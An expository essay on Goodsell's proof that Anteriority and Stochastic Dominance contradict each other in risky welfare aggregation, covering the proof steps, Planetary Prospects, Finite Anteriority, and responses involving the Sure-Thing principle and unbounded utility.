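# Zachary Goodsell's St Petersburg paradox for welfare aggregation and its bearing on longtermism

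## Two principles for judging risks to people who may or may not exist

Zachary Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, proved that two attractive principles about risk and welfare contradict each other. Anteriority is the principle that two risky options are equally good if they offer every possible person the same chances. Stochastic Dominance is the principle that better chances of better results make an option better. Goodsell is an assistant professor of philosophy at the National University of Singapore. The paper appeared in the journal *Analysis* in 2021.

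The result belongs to the theory of welfare aggregation, which concerns how the goodness of a whole state of affairs depends on how well each person in it fares. Risk and uncertainty about who will exist both make this harder to determine, and practical policy involves both. Climate policy alters future death rates, and public education alters birth rates. As Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber point out in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, such policies therefore change who will live as well as how well they will live.

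### Outcomes, prospects and totals

An *outcome* is a complete way the world might turn out, including who exists and how well their lives go. A *prospect*, sometimes called an "option" or "lottery", assigns probabilities to outcomes. *Totalism* is the view that the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it.

Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether an island will have one inhabitant or three, each with welfare 10. Under Totalism, the two outcomes have values 10 and 30. The *expected value* of the prospect is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its probability: ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20. An island certain to have two inhabitants at welfare 10 also has value 20, so the two prospects are equally good if we rank them by expected total welfare.

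Totalism is a view about outcomes, and it yields that verdict only when combined with a view about risk, a distinction Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2023) draws in *On two arguments for fanaticism*. A cautious totalist might average the square roots of the totals, and so prefer the certainty, which scores about 4.47, to the gamble, which scores about 4.32. The standard axioms of expected utility theory permit this. As Tarsney (2018) explains in *Exceeding Expectations*, they require a person who cares only about saving lives to maximise the expectation of *some* increasing function of the number saved, and that function can curve as sharply as one likes. Goodsell's main proof assumes neither Totalism nor neutrality about risk, but the easiest examples use both.

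### A game with no finite expected value

The proof adapts an old gambling puzzle. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised it in a letter of 1713, and Cramer restated it with a coin in 1728. It is named after St Petersburg, where the Imperial Academy's journal published Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper on it. In the modern version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the player receives a prize worth 2ⁿ.

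| First heads on toss | Probability | Value of prize | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| *n* | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

Each prize is twice the previous one and half as likely, so every row contributes 1 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which exceeds any finite number. Yet the player has a ¾ probability of winning 4 or less.

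Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli replied that money matters less the more of it one has. That makes the sum finite for their prizes, but the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough to compensate, or if they consist of something that does not lose value in this way. Under Totalism, happy lives are one example. If one happy life has value 1, then 2ⁿ happy lives have value 2ⁿ, however large *n* is.

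The coin will land heads sooner or later (the probability that it never does is zero), and whenever it does, the prize is finite. In the version with lives, a finite number of people come to exist. The puzzle therefore requires only what Goodsell (2023) calls unbounded utility in the doctoral dissertation *Unbounded Utility*. This means that for any probability, however small, some finite outcome is good enough that this chance of it outweighs a given sure good. By contrast, a single outcome of infinite value would outweigh the sure good at every probability above zero. Suppose that value is proportional to the number of happy lives and that one ranks prospects by expected value. To outweigh one happy life for certain, a one-in-a-thousand chance must be a chance of more than a thousand lives, and a one-in-a-million chance must be a chance of more than a million. The number of lives needed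 therefore depends on the probability, and no finite number is enough for every probability.

Giving the game a value of ∞ does not help much. If every prize is raised by 1, to 3, 5, 9 and so on, the new game is plainly better than the original. But both games have infinite expected value, so we need some other principle to explain why the new one is better.

### Stochastic Dominance

Stochastic Dominance does explain it. In Goodsell's paper, where its name is simply "Dominance", the principle has a weak and a strict part:

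- Prospect A is at least as good as prospect B if, for every possible outcome *x*, A is at least as likely as B to yield something at least as good as *x*.
- A is strictly better if, in addition, there is some outcome *x* for which A is strictly more likely than B to yield something at least that good.

Russell gives a small example in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. Ticket A gives a ½ chance of a scooter, ticket B gives a ¼ chance of the same scooter, and each otherwise gives nothing. Both tickets are certain to yield nothing or better, but A is more likely to yield a scooter or better, so A is strictly better.

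This holds even if B might win when A loses. Suppose A pays if a card drawn from a shuffled deck is red, and B pays if it is a club. If the card is a club, the holder of B rides home and the holder of A walks. But a third ticket that pays on a diamond has the same probabilities as B, and A pays whenever that third ticket does. Russell therefore traces the appeal of Stochastic Dominance to two simpler ideas: a prospect that is certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good, and prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good.

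Stochastic Dominance is a weak principle. It does not require anyone to maximise expected value, or even to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 chance of saving ten, since the second option is slightly more likely to save somebody. Critics of expected utility theory can therefore accept it. Tarsney observes that the best-known rival theories, Quiggin's rank-dependent theory and Buchak's risk-weighted theory, both satisfy Stochastic Dominance, and he knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that violates it. The original version of prospect theory, an account of how people in fact choose, allowed violations, and psychologists replaced it largely for that reason. Tarsney also argues that whatever merit someone cites in a dominated option, the dominating option is at least as likely to be at least that good, so it is hard to see how anyone could reason their way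 to the dominated one.

The usual wording of the principle needs repair for cases where some outcomes are incomparable. Russell imagines a writer choosing between two cafés, who wants good coffee and a calm room but considers neither better than the other, nor the two equally good. The first café offers both with probability ⅔ and neither with probability ⅓. The second has a ⅓ chance of both, a ⅓ chance of coffee alone and a ⅓ chance of calm alone. The first café passes the test at every outcome, though it may well be the worse choice. Repairing the principle doesn't affect Goodsell's argument, because each appeal to dominance there matches outcomes of equal probability one by one, as with the diamond ticket.

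### Anteriority

Anteriority applies to each possible person separately, rather than to whole outcomes as Stochastic Dominance does. According to Anteriority, two prospects are equally good if each possible person has the same probability of existing in both and, for every welfare level, the same probability in both of having a life at least that good, given that they exist.

The name "Anteriority" and the principle come from McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. Their version for varying populations covers only prospects on which some finite group includes everyone who might exist. They justify this limit with a case in which there is a possible person for each point on a line, and a random process picks one point and creates that person. Each possible person has probability zero of existing, as in an empty world, yet somebody is certain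 to exist. Without the limit, Anteriority would make this prospect as good as a certainty that nobody exists, which is hard to believe. Goodsell states the principle without the limit, and the contradiction depends on that. However, the proof does not need a case like the random point, because every person who matters to it has either no chance of existing or a definite positive one.

An example with one toss of a fair coin shows what Anteriority requires. Ann and Bob are possible people, each of whom would have welfare 10 if they existed.

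| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Ann exists | Bob exists |
| Both or neither | Ann and Bob exist | Nobody exists |

Ann and Bob each have a ½ chance of existing under either prospect, and each person's welfare, if they exist, is the same under both. By Anteriority, the prospects are therefore equally good. They also have the same expected total welfare, 10. But to someone who cares that there be people at all, it matters that "exactly one" guarantees a person while "both or neither" has an even chance of leaving the world empty. The prospects differ only in how Ann's existence is correlated with Bob's, which is irrelevant under Anteriority.

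Goodsell's case for the principle starts from welfarism, the idea that overall value depends only on how well individuals fare. If two prospects are exactly alike for each possible person, it is hard to see how facts about individual welfare could favour one of them. The argument is weakest in its step from each person taken separately to everyone taken together. A list of each person's chances leaves out how different people's outcomes are linked, and a welfarist about outcomes could hold that these links matter. But they would still need to explain why the links matter when they make no one's own prospects better or worse.

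Anteriority is a weak relative of *ex ante Pareto*, on which a prospect is better overall if, before the uncertainty resolves, it is better for someone and worse for no one. Ex ante Pareto is usually paired with the rule that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. Applying that rule requires knowing how good different risks are for a person, for instance whether a certain welfare of 5 is as good for Ann as an even chance of 0 or 10. Anteriority does not require such comparisons, because it applies only when each person has the same chances under both prospects. It also does not require a view on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

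### What Anteriority does in arguments for utilitarianism

Anteriority is a weak principle, but much can be derived from it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both evaluate risks by expected utility, and society respects a Pareto principle, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If utilities can also be compared between people and society is impartial, the weights are equal. Pietro Cibinel notes that this becomes an argument for utilitarianism if we equate the utilities in the theorem with welfare, as Harsanyi did. Critics have long disputed that step.

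McCarthy and colleagues rebuilt the argument from weaker premises, replacing Pareto with Anteriority. In a fixed population of two, Ann faces one set of chances and Bob another. If a fair coin decides whether they swap places, an impartiality axiom implies that the prospect becomes neither better nor worse. Ann and Bob now face the same chances, an even mixture of the two original sets. Anteriority then implies that correlating their outcomes, so that they always end up equally well off, doesn't change the overall value either. Under a last axiom, prospects that guarantee perfect equality rank the same for society as for each individual. Comparing social prospects therefore amounts to comparing average individual prospects. If individual prospects are ranked by expected utility, social prospects are ranked by expected total utility. McCarthy and colleagues extend this result to populations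 of varying size.

Gustafsson and colleagues use Anteriority to derive another building block of utilitarianism, the claim that unaffected bystanders make no difference to which outcome is better. Suppose instead that giving Ann's group welfare distribution *u* is at least as good as giving it *v* when the bystanders fare well, but that *v* is better when they fare badly. Now let a fair coin decide how the bystanders fare. Choosing *v* only when they fare badly is better than always choosing *u*, which is at least as good as choosing *v* only when they fare well. The first policy is therefore better than the last. But both give every person the same chances, so Anteriority implies that they are equally good, which is a contradiction.

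### Who can accept it

Totalists can accept Anteriority, though it limits the attitudes to risk they can take. The cautious totalist who averages the square roots of total welfare gives "exactly one" a score of about 3.16 and "both or neither" about 2.24, and so must reject the principle. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can also accept it. They adjust each person's welfare separately before adding, and in ordinary finite cases the expected value of the sum depends only on each person's own chances.

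*Ex post egalitarians* cannot, because they care about inequality in the actual outcome. An example from the economist Roger Myerson shows the clash. Ann and Bob now both certainly exist, and a coin flip decides their welfare.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Opposite luck | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

Each person has an even chance of 1 or 0 under both prospects, so by Anteriority the prospects are equally good. An ex post egalitarian prefers shared luck, because it never leaves one person better off than the other. Egalitarians who care about equal *chances* can accept Anteriority here, since the chances are equal under both prospects. In the framework of McCarthy and colleagues, they reject the impartiality axiom behind the swap.

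An ex post egalitarian might still keep Anteriority for prospects whose possible outcomes contain no inequality. This restricted version would cover the case of "exactly one" and "both or neither", since everyone who exists there has welfare 10. Goodsell's proof also refutes the restricted version, but it needs a slightly stronger supporting assumption to do so.

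## How the two principles contradict each other

Anteriority and Stochastic Dominance contradict each other only when combined with further assumptions. If only one person could ever exist, for instance, the two principles would be consistent. Goodsell derives the contradiction using four assumptions, one about which outcomes and prospects there are and three about how outcomes compare in value.

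### The supporting assumptions

*Mix-and-Match* has two parts. The first is that there are infinitely many possible people, and that for any way of assigning welfare levels to finitely many of them, there is an outcome in which exactly those people exist at those levels. The second is that for any list of positive probabilities summing to one, and any outcomes we assign to them, there is a prospect that yields those outcomes with those probabilities. The list may be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game.

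In the dissertation, Goodsell slightly weakens the first part to require free combination only within *some* infinite collection of possible people. This helps if some people could not exist without their parents, since the original wording requires an outcome that contains only the child.

*Transitivity* is the assumption that if one prospect is exactly as good as a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, then the first is exactly as good as the third. *Pairwise Anonymity* is the principle that replacing a person with someone else at the same welfare level doesn't change the value of an outcome. The proof applies Pairwise Anonymity only to outcomes with finitely many people.

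*Addition Comparability* is the least familiar of the four. It requires that there be some outcome with a finite population (Goodsell calls the outcome Ω) and some welfare level *x* such that adding two people at level *x* to Ω makes things either better or worse. One case is enough. For example, a world is surely worse if it turns out to contain two more people than we thought, both in terrible agony. Someone can accept this without holding that those two people would have been better off never existing.

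The argument refutes the version of Anteriority restricted to outcomes without inequality only if everyone in Ω is also at level *x*. One example is a world whose few inhabitants all suffer terribly, to which we add two more people who suffer just as much.

The proof does not require Totalism, risk neutrality, infinite populations or unbounded value. It would work unchanged even if the benefit of extra happy lives levelled off as their number grew, because adding two people to Ω is the only addition whose value it relies on.

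### From (A) to (F)

The argument uses two infinite lists of possible people, none of whom is in Ω. We can call the people on one list Jovians and those on the other Saturnians, because Goodsell's later example places the two groups on different planets. All of them would have welfare *x*. Each prospect below adds some of them to Ω, starting from the top of a list.

Prospect (A) is a St Petersburg game with people as prizes. It adds the first 2 Jovians with probability 1/2, the first 4 with probability 1/4, the first 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The next four prospects divide each of these probabilities into two equal halves:

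| Prospect | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B) | 2 Jovians | 2 Jovians | 4 Jovians | 4 Jovians | ... |
| (C) | 2 Jovians | 2 Saturnians | 4 Jovians | 4 Saturnians | ... |
| (D) | nobody | 2 Jovians, 2 Saturnians | nobody | 4 Jovians, 4 Saturnians | ... |
| (E) | nobody | 4 Jovians | nobody | 8 Jovians | ... |

Prospect (F) adds nobody with probability 1/2, 4 Jovians with probability 1/4, 8 Jovians with probability 1/8, and so on. Goodsell argues that each prospect is exactly as good as the next.

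1. (A) and (B) give the same outcomes the same probabilities, since 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and likewise for the rest. Each is therefore at least as good as the other by Stochastic Dominance.
2. (C) differs from (B) only in that Saturnians replace Jovians in half of the cases. By Pairwise Anonymity, applied to one person at a time, the replacements leave each outcome exactly as good as before. Stochastic Dominance then makes the two prospects equally good.
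3. (C) and (D) are equally good by Anteriority.
4. (E) differs from (D) only in that further Jovians replace the Saturnians, so Pairwise Anonymity and Stochastic Dominance apply as they did between (B) and (C).
5. (E) and (F) give the same outcomes the same probabilities. The chances of adding nobody in (E) are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to exactly 1/2.

By Transitivity, (A) is exactly as good as (F). But compare them directly:

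| Prospect | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | 2 Jovians | 4 Jovians | 8 Jovians | 16 Jovians | ... |
| (F) | nobody | 4 Jovians | 8 Jovians | 16 Jovians | ... |

(A) and (F) differ only in the first column, where (A) adds two people and (F) adds nobody. We chose Ω and *x*, as Addition Comparability allows, so that this addition makes things better or worse. If it makes things better, (A) strictly dominates (F), and if it makes things worse, (F) strictly dominates (A). Either way, the two are not equally good, which is the contradiction.

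Only the third step uses Anteriority, and its condition can be checked person by person. In (C), the first Jovian exists whenever any Jovian does, which has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. In (D), the first Jovian exists whenever anybody is added, which also has probability 1/2. The third Jovian is not included in the smallest prize, and so exists with probability 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/4 in both prospects. The fifth exists with probability 1/8 in both. The same figures hold for the Saturnians, the people in Ω are certain to exist in either case, and nobody's welfare varies. The condition for applying Anteriority therefore holds for every possible person.

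(C) and (D) differ in who exists alongside whom. In (C) a Jovian never coexists with a Saturnian, while in (D) the first Jovian exists exactly when the first Saturnian does, the second when the second does, and so on. This is the earlier contrast between "exactly one" and "both or neither", with groups in place of Ann and Bob. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) use nearly the same arrangement for a paradox about infinite populations, with two teams of hotel guests who might win cake.

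Suppose that the added lives are good and that adding more of them is better. (C) adds 2, 4, 8, 16... people with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16..., while (D) adds 0, 4, 8, 16... with the same probabilities. So (C) is the better prospect, although it gives no possible person a better chance of anything than (D) does.

### Why the game has to be endless

In a finite game, one prospect can't add more people than another unless somebody has a better chance of existing. Consider a shortened version of the game, which is not in Goodsell's paper, that stops after two rounds and adds nobody if neither round produces a prize.

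| People added | (C), stopped early | (D), stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 0 | 1/8 |

Each person is still as likely to exist in (C) as in (D). The first Jovian, for example, has a 3/8 chance in both, and the third has a 1/8 chance. The expected number of added people is 2 in both. Neither prospect stochastically dominates the other, because (C) is more likely to add at least two people, while only (D) has any chance of adding eight. Someone who ranks prospects by expected total welfare can call them equally good and satisfy both Anteriority and Stochastic Dominance.

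Adding rounds doesn't change this, as long as there is a last round. After ten rounds, (C) has a 1/2 chance of adding 2 people that (D) lacks, and (D) has a 1/2,048 chance of adding 2,048 people that (C) lacks. Each of these is worth one expected person. In general, the last column of (D) makes up for the first column of (C). An endless game has no last column, so (D) lacks the small prize and has no additional large prize to make up for it.

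The expected number of people added equals the sum of each person's chance of being added. When Anteriority applies to two prospects, each person has the same chance in both, so the sums are the same. If the sum is finite, neither prospect can dominate the other in numbers, because a dominating prospect would have a higher expected number. In Goodsell's prospects the sum is infinite, even though no outcome contains infinitely many people, so this argument does not rule out dominance.

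The same thing can happen without creating anybody. In Infinite Risky Rescue, a case from Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism*, an endless row of people is in danger and two rescue plans are available. The first saves person 1 with probability 1/3, persons 1 and 2 with probability 2/9, persons 1 to 4 with probability 4/27, and so on. The second uses the same probabilities, but saves person 2, persons 3 and 4, persons 5 to 8, and so on. The plans are equally likely to save any given number of people, yet the first gives every person in the row a better chance of rescue. Person 1 is certain to be saved under the first plan and has no chance under the second. Person 2's chance is 2/3 rather than 1/3, and persons 3 and 4 each have a chance of 4/9 rather than 2/9. In a finite row, improving everyone's chances would raise the expected number of survivors.

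In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) give an extreme case of this conflict. In their first lottery, there is a 1/3 chance that one person exists, with welfare −1. There is a 2/9 chance that this person has +1 and two newcomers have −1, a 4/27 chance that those three have +1 and four newcomers have −1, and so on. Total welfare is −1 in every outcome. But each person, if they exist, has a 2/3 chance of a good life, because they have −1 only in the first outcome that includes them. The second lottery reverses every sign, so the total is certain to be +1, but each person's chance of a good life falls to 1/3. The first lottery is therefore better for everyone, even though its total welfare is certain to be lower. Here too the conflict requires an endless series of possible outcomes, since a final group of newcomers would have no chance of +1.

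### Planetary Prospects

Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is the principle to reject, and describes a decision in which rejecting it matters. God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and records the number of tosses, *n*. She then presses one of two buttons, red or blue, at random. Neither button does anything yet. You must modify one of them to create 2ⁿ Jovians when pressed. Just before you choose, the representative of Saturn modifies the blue button to create 2ⁿ Saturnians when pressed. The two modifications do not interfere, and everyone created has welfare *x*.

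If you modify the red button, God creates either Jovians or Saturnians, which is prospect (C). If you modify the blue one, she creates both or neither, which is (D). If we again assume that more of these lives is better, you should choose red, even though blue would give every possible person exactly the same chances.

Oddly, you need to know what happened on Saturn to decide what to do on Jupiter, even though nothing you do affects Saturn. If Saturn's representative had done nothing, your two options would be equally good, since each would give a 1/2 chance of 2ⁿ Jovians. If the representative had modified the red button, blue would be better.

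Goodsell uses this against a famous argument in population ethics. *Averagism*, in its standard form, is the view that the value of an outcome depends on the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a child would have welfare 50. If everybody else in history averages 49, the birth raises the average, but if the ancient Egyptians lived well enough to raise that average to 51, the birth lowers it. Derek Parfit found this absurd. "Research in Egyptology", he wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), "cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children." Wilkinson notes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that Jeff McMahan had made the objection in 1981.

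Research about Saturn seems just as irrelevant to a decision about Jupiter, yet in Planetary Prospects it is relevant. Goodsell infers that Parfit's objection to averagism is indecisive. The case can even be changed to involve Egypt itself. Suppose God did the tossing and pressing in the distant past, and Ramesses II faced the earlier choice, with any Egyptian children who resulted living in isolation from the rest of history. You now choose whether 2ⁿ children will come into existence if God pressed red or if she pressed blue, and which is better depends in part on what Ramesses chose. Goodsell makes a stronger claim in the dissertation, that Parfit's argument would justify Anteriority if it were any good, and that Anteriority is false.

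The stronger claim is harder to accept, because one can state the objection to Averagism without mentioning risk. Wilkinson formulates the intuition behind it as the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two outcomes never changes which is better. Averagism violates this principle, since it makes the welfare of ancient Egyptians relevant to an ordinary couple deciding whether to have a child. Totalism satisfies it, and Planetary Prospects is not a counterexample, because under Totalism adding Saturnians to two outcomes never reverses their order. Saturn matters there only because the same button triggers its gamble and yours, and both gambles have infinite expected size. Goodsell does refute the broader thought that facts about unaffected people could never bear on a choice between risks.

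### A clash with only two people

The main proof needs infinitely many possible people. With stronger assumptions about welfare, two are enough. Goodsell adapts the example from the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. Assume Totalism, and assume that there is no limit to how good a single life can be. Ann and Bob are certain to exist and nobody else could. In prospect (I) they share one St Petersburg game:

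| Prospect (I) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |

In prospect (II) one of them always gets 2, while the other gets at least 4:

| Prospect (II) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | ... |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ... |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | ... |

In (II), Ann's chance of welfare 2 is 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1/2, her chance of 4 is 1/4, her chance of 8 is 1/8, and so on. She has the same chances in (I), and Bob's chances are also the same in both prospects, so the prospects are equally good by Anteriority. But the totals in (I) are 4, 8, 16... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8..., while the totals in (II) are 6, 10, 18... with the same probabilities. Each total in (II) is 2 higher than the corresponding total in (I), so (II) strictly dominates (I).

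This result applies to fewer views than the main proof does. A prioritarian who gives extra units of welfare less and less weight, up to some ceiling, can avoid it, and so can anyone who thinks there is a limit to how well a human life can go. Neither reply helps against the sequence from (A) to (F), in which every added person has the same welfare.

### Finite Anteriority

An obvious response to the main proof is to restrict Anteriority to prospects on which only finitely many possible people have any chance of existing. This restricted principle, *Finite Anteriority*, does not apply to (C) and (D) because infinitely many people might exist under each prospect, even though each outcome contains only finitely many. McCarthy and colleagues already limit their version in a similar way, so the main proof does not undermine their argument for utilitarianism. Goodsell observes that most of the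 classic problems in population ethics involve only finitely many possible people, and that Finite Anteriority can serve the same purpose in those cases as the full principle.

Goodsell asserts in the 2020 paper that Finite Anteriority is consistent with the proof's other assumptions, but omits the argument as too involved. A postscript in the dissertation gives one for the case where each person's utility is bounded. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how well any life goes, and the value of a finite outcome is the sum of these numbers. If a prospect involves at most *k* possible people, the total cannot exceed *k*, so the prospect's expected value is finite and depends only on each person's own chances, as Finite Anteriority requires. Overall value is still unbounded, because there is no limit on population size. Goodsell shows that this way of valuing outcomes is consistent with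 a set of axioms for unbounded utility that includes Stochastic Dominance.

If individual utility is unbounded, the case of Ann and Bob blocks the proof, since Finite Anteriority applies to it. The same method of proof still works if the principle is further restricted to prospects on which each person's own utility has an expected value. That excludes (I) and (II), where Ann and Bob each face a St Petersburg game. Outcomes with infinitely many people remain a difficulty. Finite Anteriority and Pairwise Anonymity together make overall value increase without limit as happy people are added, so one would expect an infinite happy population to be better than any finite level of value. Goodsell's axioms rule out such outcomes by giving every outcome a finite utility, and the postscript leaves the necessary revision to later work.

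Consistency is not a reason to believe Finite Anteriority. As Goodsell points out, an argument for Finite Anteriority that supports full Anteriority equally well must contain a mistake. The welfarist argument has this problem because it doesn't depend on how many people there might be. A totalist who ranks prospects by expected value can better explain the restriction, since individual chances determine the expected total whenever the expectations involved are finite. But that explanation assumes that expected total welfare is what matters, so it can't be used to argue from Finite Anteriority to utilitarianism.

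## Which assumption should be given up

### Rejecting Anteriority

Goodsell blames Anteriority because the steps from (A) to (F) that don't rely on it are harder to doubt. Consider the step from (B) to (C), which replaces Jovians with Saturnians in half of the cases. Someone who prefers (B) to (C) might think that some group of Jovians is better than a group of Saturnians with the same size and welfare, which is odd if the groups are otherwise alike. Or they might agree that the groups are equally good and prefer (B) anyway, but then it is unclear what makes (B) better. The step from (D) to (E) is just as hard to reject, and the steps from (A) to (B) and from (E) to (F) only regroup probabilities. That leaves the step from (C) to (D), which relies on Anteriority.

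This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how bad the alternatives are. Rejecting Anteriority also has a drawback, since (C) can then be better than (D) even though each person's chances are the same in both. Hong and Russell find something similar with harms in infinite populations. If we give up the principle that what is better for each person is better overall, putting everyone at some risk of harm can be worse than putting everyone at a greater risk of the same harm. We would then need some way to tell when reducing everyone's risk is an improvement.

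A welfarist can still accept this drawback by holding that people's welfare determines how good each outcome is, and that the outcomes and their probabilities determine how good the prospect is. On this view, a list of each person's chances is a convenient summary that works in ordinary cases but fails in some infinite ones.

### The Countable Sure-Thing principle

In the dissertation, Goodsell compares Anteriority to a principle about information. Leonard Savage's *Sure-Thing principle*, a standard axiom of decision theory, implies that if one prospect is at least as good as another both given rain and given no rain, then it is at least as good overall. The *Countable Sure-Thing principle* extends this to infinite lists of possibilities. If one prospect is at least as good as another given each possibility on the list, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given one of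 them, it is better overall.

The extended principle conflicts with Stochastic Dominance if utility is unbounded. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly. The *first-toss game* pays 2ⁿ units of utility if the first tails comes on toss *n*. The *second-toss game* is the same except that it ignores the first toss and starts counting from the second. The two games have the same probabilities of the same prizes, so they are equally good by Stochastic Dominance. But now compare them given how many tosses after the first it took to get tails:

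| Tosses after the first | Second-toss game pays | First-toss game pays | Average of the first-toss prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 or 16 | 9 |
| *n* | 2ⁿ | 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2ⁿ + 1 |

In every row, the first-toss game is an even gamble worth 1 more than the second-toss game's certain prize. The Countable Sure-Thing principle therefore implies that the first-toss game is strictly better.

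According to Goodsell, Anteriority can lead to the same kind of mistake. It compares prospects person by person, while the other principle compares them possibility by possibility. Under either principle, we then draw a conclusion about the whole from these comparisons. This works for finite lists of people or possibilities under standard assumptions, but not for infinite ones.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) defends the Countable Sure-Thing principle with a story about Lin, who values each extra dollar equally. Lin owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays in dollars. The first *n* rounds alone are worth $*n* to her, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. A stranger offers her $100 and a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for it. She spends $50 travelling to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has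 won $16. She would rather keep her own ticket than have $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have made the same decision after any other result, because every possible prize is finite.

Lin could have avoided the loss by staying at home. She would also do better by her own standards if she committed to the swap and refused to hear the result, and she should ignore the advice of a friend who had heard it. Decision theorists often defend the ordinary Sure-Thing principle by pointing to these same problems, so Russell and Isaacs think that anyone persuaded by that defence should also find the infinite version appealing. Goodsell grants that the reasoning is extremely tempting, but suggests that its failure may be another surprising feature of infinity, and that plausible ethical views require unbounded utility.

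Anteriority has no comparable defence. Only one possibility on Lin's list will turn out to be true, and she may learn which. But different people can exist together, and a list of each person's separate chances doesn't show who would exist together, as a list of possibilities does. Someone could therefore reject Anteriority and keep the Countable Sure-Thing principle.

### A consistent theory of unbounded utility

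Goodsell offers a theory called DTU, short for "decision theory with unbounded utility", in response to the worry that no reasonable theory of unbounded utility is possible if such attractive principles fail. Its axioms include Stochastic Dominance, the ordinary Sure-Thing principle, the transitivity of "at least as good as", and the assumption that any two prospects are comparable. Every outcome has a finite utility, but utilities have no upper or lower limit.

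Goodsell proves that the axioms are consistent by constructing a ranking that satisfies them. The ranking uses caps on utility. With a cap of 8, for example, every utility above 8 counts as 8 and every utility below −8 counts as −8. Every prospect then has a finite expected utility, which is 4 for the St Petersburg game and 4.75 for the improved version that pays 1 more in every case. With a cap of 16, these become 5 and 5.875. One prospect ranks at least as high as another if its capped expected utility is at least as high for every cap above some level. The improved game therefore ranks above the original, though both have infinite expected utility without a cap.

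For some pairs of prospects, the order keeps reversing as the cap rises, so this first ranking leaves them incomparable. A standard technique from set theory fills in the missing comparisons without violating the other axioms.

DTU implies that we should rank prospects by expected utility if they have finitely many possible outcomes, but it doesn't imply this for prospects with infinitely many, even when their expected utilities are finite. Consider a prospect that pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected utility is exactly 2, but its capped score is always below 2, so the ranking places it below a guaranteed 2. Goodsell concludes that ranking by expected utility needs a separate argument in such cases, and doubts that there is a good one, since the natural argument uses the Countable Sure-Thing principle.

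The consistency proof shows that someone can accept Stochastic Dominance and unbounded utility without further contradictions, as long as they don't add principles like the Countable Sure-Thing principle. It doesn't show that Anteriority is false.

### Rejecting Stochastic Dominance

Russell sees little point in ranking prospects if one that is certain to turn out better need not rank higher. We rank prospects to get better outcomes, and here we already know which prospect has the better outcome.

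The other idea behind Stochastic Dominance, *Stochastic Equivalence*, has serious opponents. It is the principle that prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane rejected it in 2009 because of an argument that Goodsell reconstructs with two coins. Someone tosses a nickel until it lands heads, which takes *n* tosses, and then tosses a dime once.

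| Gamble | Dime lands heads | Dime lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| Heads-boosted | 2ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |
| Tails-boosted | 2 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

Each of the three gambles has a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, and so on, so Stochastic Equivalence ranks them as equally good. Swapping one gamble for an equally good one seems like it should be worth nothing. But if you swap two copies of the plain gamble for the two boosted ones, you lose 2ⁿ⁺¹ and gain 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2, so you come out 2 ahead however the coins land. Seidenfeld and his colleagues kept the principle about swaps and concluded that the three gambles can't all be equally good.

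This view blocks the last step of the proof from (A) to (F). In Planetary Prospects, for example, whether anybody exists in (E) depends on the button. To compare (F) with (A) case by case, we need a version of (F) in which it depends on the number of coin tosses instead. The probabilities are the same in (E) and (F), but without Stochastic Equivalence, the two need not be equally good.

The view has advantages besides blocking the paradox. Goodsell shows that a slightly stronger principle about swaps would let us derive the Sure-Thing principle rather than assume it. The stronger principle would also let us compare two prospects by looking only at the difference between them.

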